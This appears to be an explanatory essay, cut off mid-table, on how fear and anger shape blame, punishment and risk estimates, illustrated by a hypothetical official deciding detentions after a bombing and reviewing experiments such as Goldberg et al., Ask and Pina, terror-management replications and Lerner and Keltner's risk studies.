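# Fear, anger and moral judgement, and what they mean for decisions in crises

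## What fear and anger are, and what counts as impairing a judgement

Fear and anger are unpleasant emotions that commonly follow a danger or a wrong. Both can change a person's moral judgements about who is to blame for a harm, how severely to punish it, and whether it is right to hurt some people to protect others. Psychologists study these changes mainly through experiments. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether emotion corrupts moral judgement or guides it. Western thought has mostly viewed emotion negatively, as Lerner, Li and colleagues note in *Emotion and Decision Making* (2014), but David Hume held in the eighteenth century that reason should serve the passions. The dispute matters in practice because officials and citizens make some grave moral decisions during attacks, epidemics and disasters, when emotions are strong and time is short.

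Suppose a bomb goes off in a railway station at eight in the morning. By the afternoon, the police have given an official in the interior ministry a list of twelve people who had been in contact with the man they believe planted it. The law lets her hold each of them for two days without charge. There may be a second bomb. She is frightened and furious, and she must decide before evening whom to detain.

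### The appraisals behind anger and fear

Appraisal theory holds that what people feel depends on how they interpret their situation, which psychologists call their appraisal of it. *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) links anger to a sense that someone has injured or offended oneself or a person one cares about. An angry person also tends to feel sure about what happened, to hold somebody else responsible, and to believe that she can still do something about it. People who attribute the same harm to circumstances tend to be sad, those who blame themselves feel guilt or shame, and those who cannot tell what caused it are more likely to feel fear or anxiety. So the official may be angry when she thinks about the bomber and afraid when she thinks about the second bomb, because she does not know where it is or whether it exists.

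Emotions also affect how people interpret events. Anger makes other people seem more responsible, and seeing them as more responsible makes people angrier. Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework builds on the first of these effects, and proposes that an emotion inclines people to interpret later events in line with the appraisal associated with it.

Textbook accounts usually associate anger with certainty, human control of events and blame, and fear with uncertainty and events outside human control. The evidence for these associations is uneven. In an early study summarised in *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988), people recalled occasions when they had felt one particular emotion. Anger was associated with another person's agency and moderate certainty, and fear with strong uncertainty. When Ellsworth and Smith questioned students around a real mid-term examination,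 they found no link between anger and certainty, and the link between fear and uncertainty was weaker than they had predicted. They then reversed the procedure, asking 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted a given appraisal, such as "someone else was responsible" or "I was uncertain", and only afterwards asking what they had felt. Who was responsible made the expected difference to anger, guilt and sadness, but certainty did not. Most of the students also reported a blend of two or more emotions, and officials in a crisis probably feel a blend too.

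Yeo and Ong (2024) pooled the results of 251 reports in *Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions*. They report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| Appraisal | Anger | Fear | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something else was responsible | .37 | .07* | .05* |
| The situation was fair | −.39 | −.20 | −.07* |
| There was a threat | .37 | .47 | .47 |
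| I had control over the situation | −.12 | −.30 | −.32 |
| I was certain what was happening | −.16* | −.28 | −.30 |

*Not reliably different from zero. The figure for fairness and anxiety comes from one study.

Blame separates anger from fear most clearly. Its correlations with the two emotions differ by .30, compared with .19 for fairness and .18 for control. In these data, angrier people are not more certain and, if anything, are less so. People who feel in control of a situation do not feel angrier either. These results may differ from the theory partly because "control" sometimes means one's own power over events and sometimes means that people, not circumstances, caused them. Another reason may be that the correlations compare more anger with less anger across all sorts of situations, while the theory compares anger with fear. The data modestly support the theory's comparison, since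 anger is less closely tied to uncertainty and helplessness than fear is.

Correlations also can't show whether the appraisal produces the feeling. *Feeling within reason* (Rebasso, 2023) tested this in two survey experiments. Participants read about real political issues in texts that varied how certain a problem was, how far anyone could control it, and whether someone was clearly responsible. Clear responsibility raised anger in both experiments, while certainty raised it in only one. No distinct appraisal produced anxiety, which seemed instead to appear when responsibility was ambiguous. Blame is therefore the most reliable of the three appraisals that textbooks associate with anger.

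### What the two emotions incline people to do

Emotions also come with action tendencies, meaning a readiness to act in a certain way. Angry people want to change the situation and, in the phrase Lerner and Tiedens take from earlier research, to "move against" whoever or whatever stands in the way. Psychologists class this as approach. They class fear as avoidance, because frightened people want to get away from the danger or want it gone.

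One decision can serve both tendencies. The official might detain all twelve people because she wants them where they can do no harm, or because she wants somebody punished for what happened that morning. An observer could not tell which emotion was at work from the number of detentions alone. Wayne (2023) therefore asked participants about both their support for retaliation and their reasons for it in *Terrified or Enraged?*, a survey experiment with 5,499 American adults on attitudes after terrorist attacks. The study separated the wish to punish from the wish to prevent another attack.

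Fear needs to be distinguished from anxiety, threat and acute stress. Anxiety is the closest to fear. Psychologists commonly speak of fear when a person can point to the danger and of anxiety when the danger is vague or lies ahead, but the two have nearly the same appraisals in Yeo and Ong's figures, and many studies measure them together. Threat is a danger, or a person's belief that there is one. Wayne points out that surveys after terrorist attacks often record a high sense of threat and that researchers then write about fear, although only a minority of respondents report strong fear and anger is an equally possible response. Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand or threat. Experimenters often produce it by making people speak in public, and a stressed speaker may be afraid, angry or neither. Findings about stress or threat are therefore not necessarily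 findings about fear.

### Where the emotion comes from

The official's anger at the bombing is an integral emotion, meaning one that arises from the matter being judged. If she were also still angry about a quarrel with her landlord at breakfast, that anger would be incidental, meaning that it has some other cause but is still present when she makes her decision. Lerner and colleagues describe integral emotion as both helpful and hazardous. For example, fear of flying is integral to the choice between a plane and a car, but it can lead people to drive even though driving the same distance is much deadlier.

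Studies also differ in whether they use a questionnaire to measure dispositional emotion, a person's general tendency to become afraid or angry, or induce a passing episode of the emotion in the laboratory. Questionnaires are cheap and measure something stable, but people prone to anger differ from people prone to fear in many other ways, and any of these might explain a difference in their judgements. Randomly assigning people to an induced emotion removes that problem, but the feeling is weaker and more artificial. Agreement between the two methods is therefore stronger evidence than a result from either alone. *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that angry people made more optimistic estimates of risk than fearful people under both methods.

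An emotion induction may use a film, music or a writing task. Experimenters need to disguise its purpose, because participants who see through it may simply give the answers that an angry person ought to give. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) told 133 students that the hour would contain two short, unrelated studies. In the first, supposedly about reactions to videos, most of the students watched a scene in which a man beats up a helpless teenager; a control group did not see it. Participants then rated 17 emotions, listed alphabetically so that anger would not stand out. In the supposed second study, they answered questions about negligence cases that had nothing to do with the film. At the end the experimenters asked, in steps, what the participants thought the research was about, and none had guessed the hypothesis.

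Researchers use the ratings to check whether the induction worked. On a scale from 1 to 8, those who had seen the beating averaged 4.18 for anger and related feelings, against 1.56 in the control group. Researchers express such gaps as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The statistics that Goldberg and colleagues report imply a d of about 1.8. The effect on people's judgements is a separate quantity and can be far smaller than this effect on their feelings.

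Wayne needed integral emotion and so used a writing task. Participants read an invented news report of an attack in the United States, which they believed was real until the researcher told them otherwise at the end. Some then wrote about aspects of terrorism that had made them very angry, others about what had frightened or reassured them. This task is much closer to the official's situation than a film about a bully is. Its results are also harder to interpret, because a person who writes about why terrorism makes her angry is going over reasons for blame as well as feeling anger, and either could affect her judgement. Experimenters accept that incidental inductions are less realistic because they keep the feeling separate from the reasons.

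Both methods depend on what participants say they feel. Bodily measures don't offer a clear alternative, because a meta-analysis by Siegel (2018) found no pattern of responses such as heart rate and sweating that was unique to one emotion. Pure emotions are also hard to produce. Goldberg and colleagues warn that disgust almost always accompanies anger, and Wayne's anger score is an average of anger, outrage and disgust. A reported effect of "anger" is therefore usually an effect of anger mixed with related emotions such as disgust.

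Some studies in this field are registered reports, in which a journal reviews and accepts the plan of a study before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. Wayne and Rebasso both used preregistration, a weaker safeguard in which researchers file their plan in advance but no journal has agreed to publish the results.

### Four tests of impairment

An experiment of this kind can show that an emotion changes a judgement, but whether the change is for the worse depends on the standard used. Pham's 2007 review, *Emotion and Rationality*, uses three: whether reasoning is sound and beliefs are accurate, whether a person's choices fit her own aims, and whether her conduct fits social or moral goals. Pham concludes that, by these standards, any general verdict that emotion is rational or irrational would mislead. Four more specific tests are useful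 for moral judgements made under fear or anger.

A judgement is impaired if it is affected by something that is not a reason for it. The official's quarrel with the landlord has no bearing on whether twelve strangers helped a bomber. If the official would have released four of them had the quarrel not happened, the judgement was impaired, whichever decision was better. Incidental inductions, which provoke an emotion unrelated to the case being judged, test for this. Goldberg and colleagues state the underlying norm that people should judge each case on its merits. The test is harder to apply to integral emotion, which the case itself provokes, because the bombing gives the official reasons as well as feelings.

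The factual parts of the judgement may also become less accurate. The official has to judge how likely it is that a given man was involved, and what he intended when he lent the bomber a van. These questions have right answers, even if nobody knows them at the time. Fear can change an estimate without making it less accurate. If three of the twelve were involved, and she guesses two when afraid but would have guessed one when calm, fear has brought her closer to the truth. A study can show this kind of impairment only if it has a correct answer to compare the estimates with, and a study of how many years in prison an offender deserves does not have one.

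Another test is whether a judgement is consistent with the person's own principles. Suppose the official has said for years that nobody should lose their liberty for belonging to the same mosque or football club as a criminal. If she detains a man on that ground alone while still holding the principle, her judgement fails by her own standards. The test is attractive because it doesn't require agreement about ethics, but someone with vicious principles can pass it. It also takes care to apply, since a person who seems to have broken a principle may have changed her mind about it.

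Finally, the person may disown the judgement once she is calm. She reads the file a month later and cannot recognise her own reasoning. This is good evidence of impairment but not proof, because calm people make mistakes too. By then she knows there was no second bomb, which she could not have known when she decided, and being safe makes it easy to forget what the danger looked like. A fair test would ask what she thinks of the decision given only the information she had at the time.

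Fear can change a judgement a good deal without making it fail any of these. Let p be the probability that a particular man is involved. On a simple view, the official should detain him when p times the harm of leaving an accomplice free is greater than (1 − p) times the harm of locking up an innocent person. If she counts the first harm as three times the second, she should detain him when p is above 25 per cent. If she counts it as nine times the second, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Suppose the evidence puts p at 15 per cent. If she ordinarily uses the first weighting but uses the second when afraid, her fear will lead her to detain a man she would otherwise release.

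The chance of a second bomb moved her, and it is a reason to give more weight to the harm an accomplice could do. Her estimate of 15 per cent is as accurate as the evidence allows, and she would have made the same estimate when calm. She has always thought that brief detention on thin evidence is acceptable when many lives are in immediate danger, and when she rereads the file a month later she stands by the decision. Fear may even have helped by keeping the second bomb in her mind while colleagues were busy with the press. Some evidence suggests that decisions suffer when such feelings are missing. Lerner and colleagues cite patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobe that links emotion with thought, who kept choosing a risky financial option to the point of bankruptcy although they understood that it was a poor one. Those patients had lost a capacity for emotion, so they are weak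 evidence of how much fear is useful to a healthy official.

The man she detained may turn out to be innocent, and he may say that 15 per cent was never enough to hold him for two days. He could be right. He would then be objecting to the principle she had held all along, which she could have applied just as wrongly when calm.

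## How anger and threat change blame and punishment

Fear changed how much weight the official gave to the harm an accomplice might do, but not her estimate of the man's guilt. Anger may change that estimate. Suppose one of the twelve lent the bomber a van and says he thought it was for moving furniture. If she is angry, she may find this harder to believe. If her estimate of the probability that he was involved then rises from 15 to 30 per cent, she will detain him whichever of her two weightings she uses.

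Psychologists describe a sequence of steps from anger to punishment. An angry person needs less evidence to conclude that someone meant harm, and gives less weight to mitigating facts such as bad instructions or pressure at work. The accused therefore seems more culpable, and the angry person wants a heavier penalty. Goldberg and colleagues list earlier experiments that support parts of this sequence, even when the anger was unrelated to the case. They call a person in this state an "intuitive prosecutor", as opposed to an intuitive scientist, who wants to know why the harm happened.

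On their account, the prosecutor has the social function of protecting a group's rules, which weaken if people can break them without punishment. Anger makes the group's members ready to enforce them. Once a wrongdoer has been punished, anger should therefore stop affecting people's other judgements, even if they still feel it. This prediction does not follow from a simpler theory of anger.

### Anger at a wrong that went unpunished

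The film experiment described earlier, in which students watched a man beat up a teenager, tested this prediction. Before the film, the experimenter told some students that the attacker had received an appropriate punishment. She told others that he had been caught but had escaped punishment on a technicality, and told a third group nothing about his fate.

Everyone, including the control group that had seen no film, then read four cases of negligence or recklessness. In one, a parking attendant hurrying to earn tips leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a steep hill, and it rolls into a motor scooter. His employer has never told him what to do with such cars. In another, a factory foreman notices a loose safety guard but keeps the assembly line running, and a worker loses two fingers. Participants rated how intentional and reckless each act was, how much blame and punishment the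 person deserved, and how much money he should pay. Goldberg and colleagues averaged these ratings into a score for punitiveness.

The three groups that saw the film were about equally angry, but they differed in whether angrier members were also more punitive. The table gives this link as R², the share of the variation in punitiveness that is associated with variation in anger. The last two columns show how strongly the punishment participants chose was related to the intent they perceived, before and after controlling for anger.

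| What participants heard about the attacker | People | Anger and punitiveness (R²) | Intent and punishment | The same, allowing for anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He escaped punishment | 29 | .51 | .43 | .26* |
| He received an appropriate punishment | 27 | .03 | .60 | .57 |
| Nothing | 50 | .01 | .34 | .37 |
| No film | 27 | .00 | – | – |

*Not reliably different from zero.

Anger predicted harshness towards Bill and the others only among students who believed that the attacker had got away with it. Among those who had not heard what happened to him, anger made no detectable difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that people may need an explicit reason, such as knowing that justice has failed, before they act on their anger in this way.

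The groups are small, so an R² of .51 is compatible with a true figure anywhere between about .2 and .75. The link between anger and punitiveness within each group is also only a correlation, because the experimenters randomly assigned the news about the attacker but not how angry each student felt. Students who anger easily may be more punitive in general. That can't explain the whole pattern, since such students should have been in every group and produced the same link in each, but it leaves open how much of the .51 is an effect of anger. Eight students in the unpunished group were hardly angered by the film and were lenient afterwards, so the strong link comes partly from unusually mild students, not only from furious ones. Goldberg and colleagues also don't report that the unpunished group was harsher on average than the other groups.

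They also conclude that students in the unpunished group stopped taking intent into account, because the link between intent and punishment was no longer reliable after the analysis allowed for anger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the remaining link of .26 is not far below the .37 in the group that had heard nothing, and the .37 counted as reliable partly because that group was much larger.

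Goldberg and colleagues reject the idea that the students were reasoning sensibly from the news that courts let offenders off, because none of the students saw a connection between the film and the negligence cases. This doesn't quite rule out the idea, since people don't always notice what has influenced them. But one failed prosecution is no reason to think worse of a parking attendant, so a judgement that shifted because of it would be impaired.

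After a bombing, people often don't know for some time whether anyone will be punished. The experiment gives some reason to hope that this uncertainty alone does not turn their anger on bystanders. But it did not include an attacker who was never caught, which Goldberg and colleagues expected to provoke the most outrage.

In describing this experiment, Ask and Pina (2011), in *On Being Angry and Punitive*, wrongly state that anger also predicted punitiveness among students who had heard nothing about the attacker's fate, and that there was no control condition. But they are right that the experiment could not separate the effect of anger from the character of people who become angry, and they designed their own study to do so.

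### Seeing intent

Ask and Pina randomly assigned 143 students at a Swedish university to read one of three short texts and imagine themselves in it. The texts described an unfair employer who took the credit for other people's work, a grandfather's death from cancer, and an ordinary day. The researchers included the sad text to check whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect as anger. The students then read about Jakob, the treasurer of a sports club, in what they believed was a separate study. Jakob had withdrawn money to pay for renovations and had not returned the roughly $1,000 left over. He said he had forgotten.

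The case depends on whether Jakob had what lawyers call *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. He is an embezzler if he meant to keep the money, but only careless if he forgot. The students rated his intent, his control over what happened, and the punishment he deserved, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Angry | Sad | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 4.52 | 4.11 | 3.87 |
| Control | 6.23 | 6.00 | 5.73 |
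| Punishment | 3.80 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

Angry students gave higher ratings than neutral students on all three measures, so anger did have a causal effect on punishment in this study. The differences are equivalent to a d of about 0.5 to 0.6, far smaller than the effect of the texts on the students' feelings. Angry students were also reliably more punitive than sad ones, which shows that anger in particular raises punitiveness. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how much intent or control they saw, so the study does not quite show the same for perceived intent.

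Ask and Pina then examined how anger had produced the harsher penalties, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Anger raised the punishment rating by 0.70 of a point compared with the neutral group. About half of that increase, 0.34, went through perceived intent. About 0.06 went through perceived control, an amount not reliably different from zero. The remaining 0.30 was unexplained by either. Because this remainder was not statistically significant, Ask and Pina treat it as no evidence of a direct path from anger to punishment, but a real direct effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

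The finding about intent fits the proposed sequence, in which an angry person first sees a guilty mind in someone and then punishes him. The sequence could also run the other way. According to culpable control theory, which Ask and Pina set out to test, anger makes people want to punish someone, and they then interpret the evidence so that he seems to deserve it. Under the appraisal-tendency framework, anger would make Jakob seem more responsible without any prior wish to punish him. The students gave all their ratings in one sitting, so both theories predict the same ratings. The difference matters to someone like the official because more evidence might correct her if she has simply misread the evidence about the van, but she may misread the new evidence as well if she is looking for a reason to detain its owner.

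The story may explain why perceived control dropped out. Nothing in it suggests that circumstances prevented Jakob from returning the money, and even neutral students rated his control close to the top of the scale. The story also contains hardly any mitigating facts, so the study is a poor test of the middle step in the sequence, the neglect of such facts.

### Paying to punish

People lose nothing by giving a rating. To find out whether anger also affects punishment when the punisher loses something by it, economists and psychologists use a game with three players. The first player divides ten points between himself and a second player, who has to accept. The third player watches and has five points of her own. For each point she gives up, the first player loses two. She gains nothing by this, so the number of points she gives up measures how much she wants him punished.

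In the first of three experiments in Gummerum, Van Dillen and colleagues' *Costly Third-Party Interventions* (2016), 149 adults in southern England played the third party in a game whose points were raffle tickets for shopping vouchers. Before playing, half of them wrote about an event that had made them furious, and the others wrote about the previous night's dinner. They then spent three minutes either watching a blank screen or playing Tetris.

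Among participants who had watched the blank screen, angry ones spent more on punishment than calm ones, mostly in response to the most unequal divisions. Anger had no effect on punishment among those who had played Tetris. Gummerum and colleagues conclude that anger from an unrelated source influences a decision only if people keep attending to it. But after the game, the angered players no longer reported being reliably angrier than the calm ones, so Tetris may simply have ended their anger. Three minutes of distraction appears to have been enough to stop anger from affecting punishment, though an annoying memory in a laboratory must be much easier to set aside than a bombing.

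In a second experiment, the third player could spend her points to compensate the second player, who had received too little, but not to punish the first. Angry participants gave less than calm ones, though again only after the blank screen. Anger therefore made people more willing to spend points on punishment and less willing to spend them on compensating the victim, although both respond to the same injustice. This result is hard to explain if anger is simply a desire for fairness.

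The effect of anger may depend on whose injury people are angry about. Only 15 per cent of the events participants recalled in the second experiment involved harm to somebody else. In a third experiment, people who recalled an injustice to a person they cared about paid more in compensation than people who recalled an injustice to themselves. The third experiment had no calm group, so it can't show whether anger on another's behalf makes people more generous than they would otherwise be or only cancels the effect of feeling personally wronged.

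*Ire and Punishment* found that angry people paid less attention to how unfair an offer was when deciding whether to punish it, but still distinguished fair offers from unfair ones. Gummerum, López-Pérez and colleagues compared eight-year-olds, thirteen-year-olds and adults, using the same kind of writing task to induce anger. In one experiment, 210 participants were themselves offered a share of ten points and could refuse it, which left both sides with nothing. Calm participants refused more often the smaller their share was. Angry participants refused nearly all unequal offers at similar rates, but they were no more likely than calm participants to refuse an equal split.

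A second experiment used the three-player game with 208 different participants. Angry adults punished unequal divisions more often and more severely than calm adults did, but treated fair divisions no differently. Anger did not change how severely children punished unfairness to other people, and it made adolescents more severe in all cases. It is mildly reassuring that the angry adults' extra severity fell on players who had been unfair, but those players' conduct was never in doubt because the division was shown on the screen. Jakob's guilt was uncertain, as is that of the man who lent the van. Anger seems most likely to harm an innocent person when someone has to infer what that person intended.

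### Outrage and the size of the penalty

All of these inductions produced incidental anger. Anger at a real crime is mostly integral, and it may follow the crime's moral features quite closely. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2022) reports that moral outrage rose when severe harm was combined with culpable intent, a pattern not found for anger, contempt or disgust. Of these emotions, only outrage statistically accounted for the link between that combination and the punishment people chose. Sadness reduced punishment for accidental harm.

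On this evidence, outrage responds to the two things that criminal law also cares about most. But people who say they are outraged are already saying that somebody has done a serious wrong, so ratings of outrage and of deserved punishment match closely partly because of what the word means. An angry person who wrongly concludes that Jakob stole the money will be outraged at him too, and her outrage will fit the facts as she sees them. The evidence therefore does not show that outrage is a reliable guide while anger is a distorting one.

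Sunstein (2024), in *The outrage heuristic*, gives outrage a larger role. He argues that people use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, in which they decide how much punishment an act deserves by how outraged they are. The article reviews research he did with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, in which thousands of Americans judged personal-injury cases. When people used a scale from zero to six, their outrage closely predicted how severely they wanted to punish, and rich and poor, old and young, and black and white respondents largely agreed. The agreement disappeared when they had to name a sum of money, and groups that had all rated a case four might award $500,000 or $10 million.

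Sunstein's explanation is that a dollar scale has no upper limit and no agreed reference point, so each person must invent a conversion from outrage to dollars. The experiments on anger have the same problem. A rise of 0.7 on Ask and Pina's scale does not correspond to any particular fine or prison term, and two judges whose anger rose equally might lengthen a sentence by very different amounts.

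In a study of about 3,000 people eligible for jury service, group discussion made verdicts on punishment more extreme. Participants first gave private ratings and then agreed on a verdict in groups of six. Groups whose members had privately favoured severe punishment gave verdicts more severe than their median private rating, while groups whose members had favoured leniency gave more lenient ones. Money awards rose in both kinds of case. For a man who nearly drowned on a defectively built yacht, the median award was $450,000 before discussion and $1 million after it. One jury awarded $50 million, although the highest figure any of its members had chosen privately was $10 million.

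Sunstein also argues that people who rely on outrage neglect deterrence. According to the economic theory of punishment, penalties should be larger when offenders are less likely to be caught. If only half are caught, those caught should pay twice the cost of the harm they did, so that the average penalty per offence equals the harm. Sunstein and his colleagues gave people the same case with different chances of detection and found that the chances did not affect the penalties people chose. When asked directly, most people rejected a policy of adjusting penalties this way.

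He describes the resulting penalties as serious errors from a utilitarian point of view. Someone who believes that punishment should match what the offender deserves, however, will see no error in ignoring the odds that the offender will be caught. Another of his criticisms doesn't depend on a theory of punishment. People's outrage depends on the kind of case they have in mind, so they compare one injury with other injuries and one fraud with other frauds. Penalties set separately within each category can form a pattern that the same people would reject, by their own principles, if they saw all the cases side by side. The ratings do not prove that outrage causes the severity, though. People may decide that an act was very bad and therefore report both strong outrage and a wish for heavy punishment.

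### Thoughts of death and a judge's bail decision

The evidence on threat began with a study of bail decisions. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, gave questionnaires to municipal court judges in a large city in the south-western United States, and 22 judges returned them. About half of the judges were asked to write about what would happen as they physically died and what emotions the thought of their own death aroused. Every judge then set bail, the sum a defendant must put up to be released before trial, for a woman accused of prostitution. Those who had written about death set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the others.

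The experiment was designed to test terror management theory, which holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by believing in their culture's values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend those values and punish anyone who violates them. Rosenblatt and colleagues found support for this among students. In one experiment, the reminder raised bail only among students who disapproved of prostitution, from $78 to $414. In another, it also raised the reward students recommended for a woman who had helped the police catch a violent mugger, from $1,112 to $3,476.

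This study can't show what a frightened judge would do, because the judges who wrote about death reported no more anxiety or hostility than the others did. In one of the student experiments, the reminder of death was associated with more positive feelings, and in another it made no reliable difference to pulse or to the skin's electrical resistance. Rosenblatt and colleagues used these results to argue that a bad mood could not explain the harsher bail.

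The ninefold difference in bail between the two groups of judges only just reached statistical significance. The reported statistics also imply that bail varied widely among the judges who had thought about death, with a standard deviation of around $600, so a few very high sums may account for much of the difference.

Later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce such effects. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, used the bail task in two online studies of American adults. In the first, with 203 participants, those who had written about their own death set bail at $383, against $328 for the rest. In the second, with 103 participants, the death group set the lower figure, $244 against $321. Neither difference was reliable, and participants' disapproval of prostitution made no difference. Across five studies with various measures, the pooled effect of the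 death reminders was indistinguishable from zero. Treger and colleagues had not planned these studies as exact replications, and they tested paid online participants rather than judges. In the first study, some of the comparison group had written about the end of all human life, a topic that also involves death.

Larger tests of the theory have measured other outcomes, usually how people respond to criticism of their country. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues tested more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories and found no reliable effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis of the same data under many assumptions, and most of the resulting analyses gave evidence against an effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel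 measures* reports two further failed replications, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

Several hundred published studies, by contrast, do report effects. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 of them, depending on the analysis. They estimated that an exact repetition of a typical successful study would succeed only 19 to 25 per cent of the time, which suggests that many unsuccessful studies were never published. One method of correcting for this put the average effect at about zero or slightly below. They still concluded that some of the studies had probably detected a real effect. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile commentary on the review, replies that nobody can tell which ones, and that all the significant results could have arisen without any real effect.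 Even if Chen and colleagues are right, an experiment with 22 judges is weak evidence that threat makes courts harsher.

In a *Registered Replication Report* from 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, questions about death did bring thoughts of death to mind. However, those thoughts do not reliably change how people judge someone else. In Treger and colleagues' two bail studies, participants' opinion of prostitution predicted the bail they set better than the reminders of death did. Each additional point of approval on a seven-point scale went with roughly $50 less bail in the first study and $40 less in the second.

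## How fear and anger change estimates of risk

Officials justify detention without charge, quarantine and evacuation by the harm these measures may prevent, whereas punishment responds to what somebody has already done. Holding twelve people whom no court has convicted may be defensible if a second bomb is likely, but is very hard to defend if it is not. An emotion that changes an official's estimate of the danger can therefore change what she should do by her own principles, without changing the principles.

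### One test, three estimates

Suppose the official is choosing between detaining all twelve people for two days and detaining none of them. She thinks a second attack would be as bad as wrongly detaining 1,000 people for that long. If an attack is planned, she puts the chance that the detentions would stop it at 20 per cent. To be cautious, she counts all twelve as innocent, so the cost of the policy is 12 wrongful detentions. If q is the probability of a second attack, the policy passes her test when

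q × 0.2 × 1,000 > 12,

which means when q is above 6 per cent.

| Her state | Estimated chance of a second attack | Expected benefit | Cost | Does the policy pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | 8 | 12 | No |
| Afraid | 10% | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Angry | 3% | 6 | 12 | No |

In the earlier example, fear made her give more weight to the harm an accomplice could do. Here the weights are the same in every row, and only the estimate differs. A change in the estimate affects her decision only if the estimate crosses 6 per cent. Fear that raised it from 4 to 5 per cent, or from 20 to 40, would not change what she decides.

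The percentages are invented, but the direction of each effect matches the best-known theory in this field, that fear raises estimates of danger and anger lowers them.

### From appraisal to estimate

Lerner and Keltner proposed the appraisal-tendency framework in 2000 to explain how fear and anger can affect judgement differently even though both are unpleasant. Psychologists had previously sorted the effects of emotion mainly by valence, meaning whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, and so expected fear and anger to have much the same effect, making people pessimistic. The framework uses six dimensions from appraisal theory on which people interpret events: pleasantness, effort, attention, certainty, control and responsibility. Fear and anger are at opposite ends of certainty and control.

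On this account, people interpret new events in line with an emotion's appraisal until the problem that provoked the emotion is settled. Someone who has just been frightened has been seeing events as unpredictable and beyond her control, so a new danger seems that way too, and therefore more likely to strike. An angry person has been seeing events as clear and open to human control, so the same danger seems manageable. Anger should therefore make people optimistic about risk, much as happiness does.

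Fear and anger should change estimates of risk only where a situation leaves room for interpretation. Mood doesn't change anyone's estimate of the odds of a fair coin toss, and most people agree that they can't do much about whether a thief picks their car. Emotion is much more likely to affect the official's estimate of the chance of a second bomb, because she has scraps of evidence that she could read in several ways.

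Yeo and Ong's correlations supported the contrast between anger and fear, but did not support the claim that angrier people feel more certain or more in control. The correlations therefore give little reason to expect that anger makes people more optimistic than they would be when calm.

### The four original studies

*Fear, anger, and risk* reports four studies that tested the framework. In the first, 75 students filled in questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and to anger, then answered a problem devised by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. In the problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government adopts one of two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people will certainly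 die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Both programmes save 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. People usually prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, a pattern known as the framing effect. The students in Lerner and Keltner's study showed this effect too. But under either wording, fearful students leaned towards the certain option and angry students towards the gamble.

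The problem states every probability, so it can't show that an emotion changed anyone's estimate. It measures how willing people are to gamble with lives when they know the odds, and neither answer is a mistake. Detention is like insurance in that the official accepts a certain and fairly small loss to guard against a disaster. If fear makes her both expect an attack and dislike gambling, she has two reasons to detain.

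In the second study, 601 students estimated how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience 26 good and bad events, such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack before the age of 50. Students prone to fear were pessimistic, while those prone to anger were optimistic and resembled happy students more than fearful ones.

For the third study, Lerner and Keltner first had people rate how certain and how controllable each event was. They called an event ambiguous if its ratings fell in the middle, and unambiguous if it was clearly certain and controllable or clearly neither. They then tested 118 people in the laboratory who had scored high on fear, anger or happiness but not on the other two. Angry and fearful people differed much less about the unambiguous events than about the ambiguous ones, as the framework predicts. An experimenter asked the questions face to face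 to check whether angry and happy people had only been boasting on paper, but the differences remained.

Those three studies measured dispositions, so they could not show that anger causes optimism. In the fourth, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger, and the two emotions again had opposite effects on estimates of risk. Perceived control statistically accounted for part of the difference, but certainty did not. This agrees with the evidence on appraisals, where certainty was an unreliable sign of anger. In a national experiment in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear also raised estimates of danger and anger lowered them.

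### A registered report with 780 people

By March 2022, Google Scholar listed almost 5,000 citations of Lerner and Keltner's article, but no direct replication had appeared. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025) published one in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*. They were concerned that sorting people into an "angry group" and a "fearful group" discards information about how angry or fearful each person is, and that a few of the original results had reached significance only because Lerner and Keltner used a more lenient one-tailed test.

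Lu and colleagues recruited 780 Americans online, with an average age of 43. Each filled in the emotion questionnaires, rated 23 of the original events on a scale from −4 (much less likely to happen to me than to others of my age and sex) to 4 (much more likely), and answered the disease problem. The researchers called the disease a pandemic and multiplied the number of victims by 1,000, because 600 deaths might no longer seem like a pandemic after Covid-19.

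The table gives their results for anger and fear. Positive numbers mean more optimism or, in the last row, a stronger preference for the gamble. The columns marked "alone" are simple correlations. The other two columns show how many points the answer rises for each extra point on the emotion questionnaire, among people who are equal in happiness and in the other unpleasant emotion.

| Outcome | Anger alone | Fear alone | Anger, others equal | Fear, others equal |
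|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | −.15 | −.39 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| Good events | .06* | −.18 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Bad events | −.28 | −.36 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
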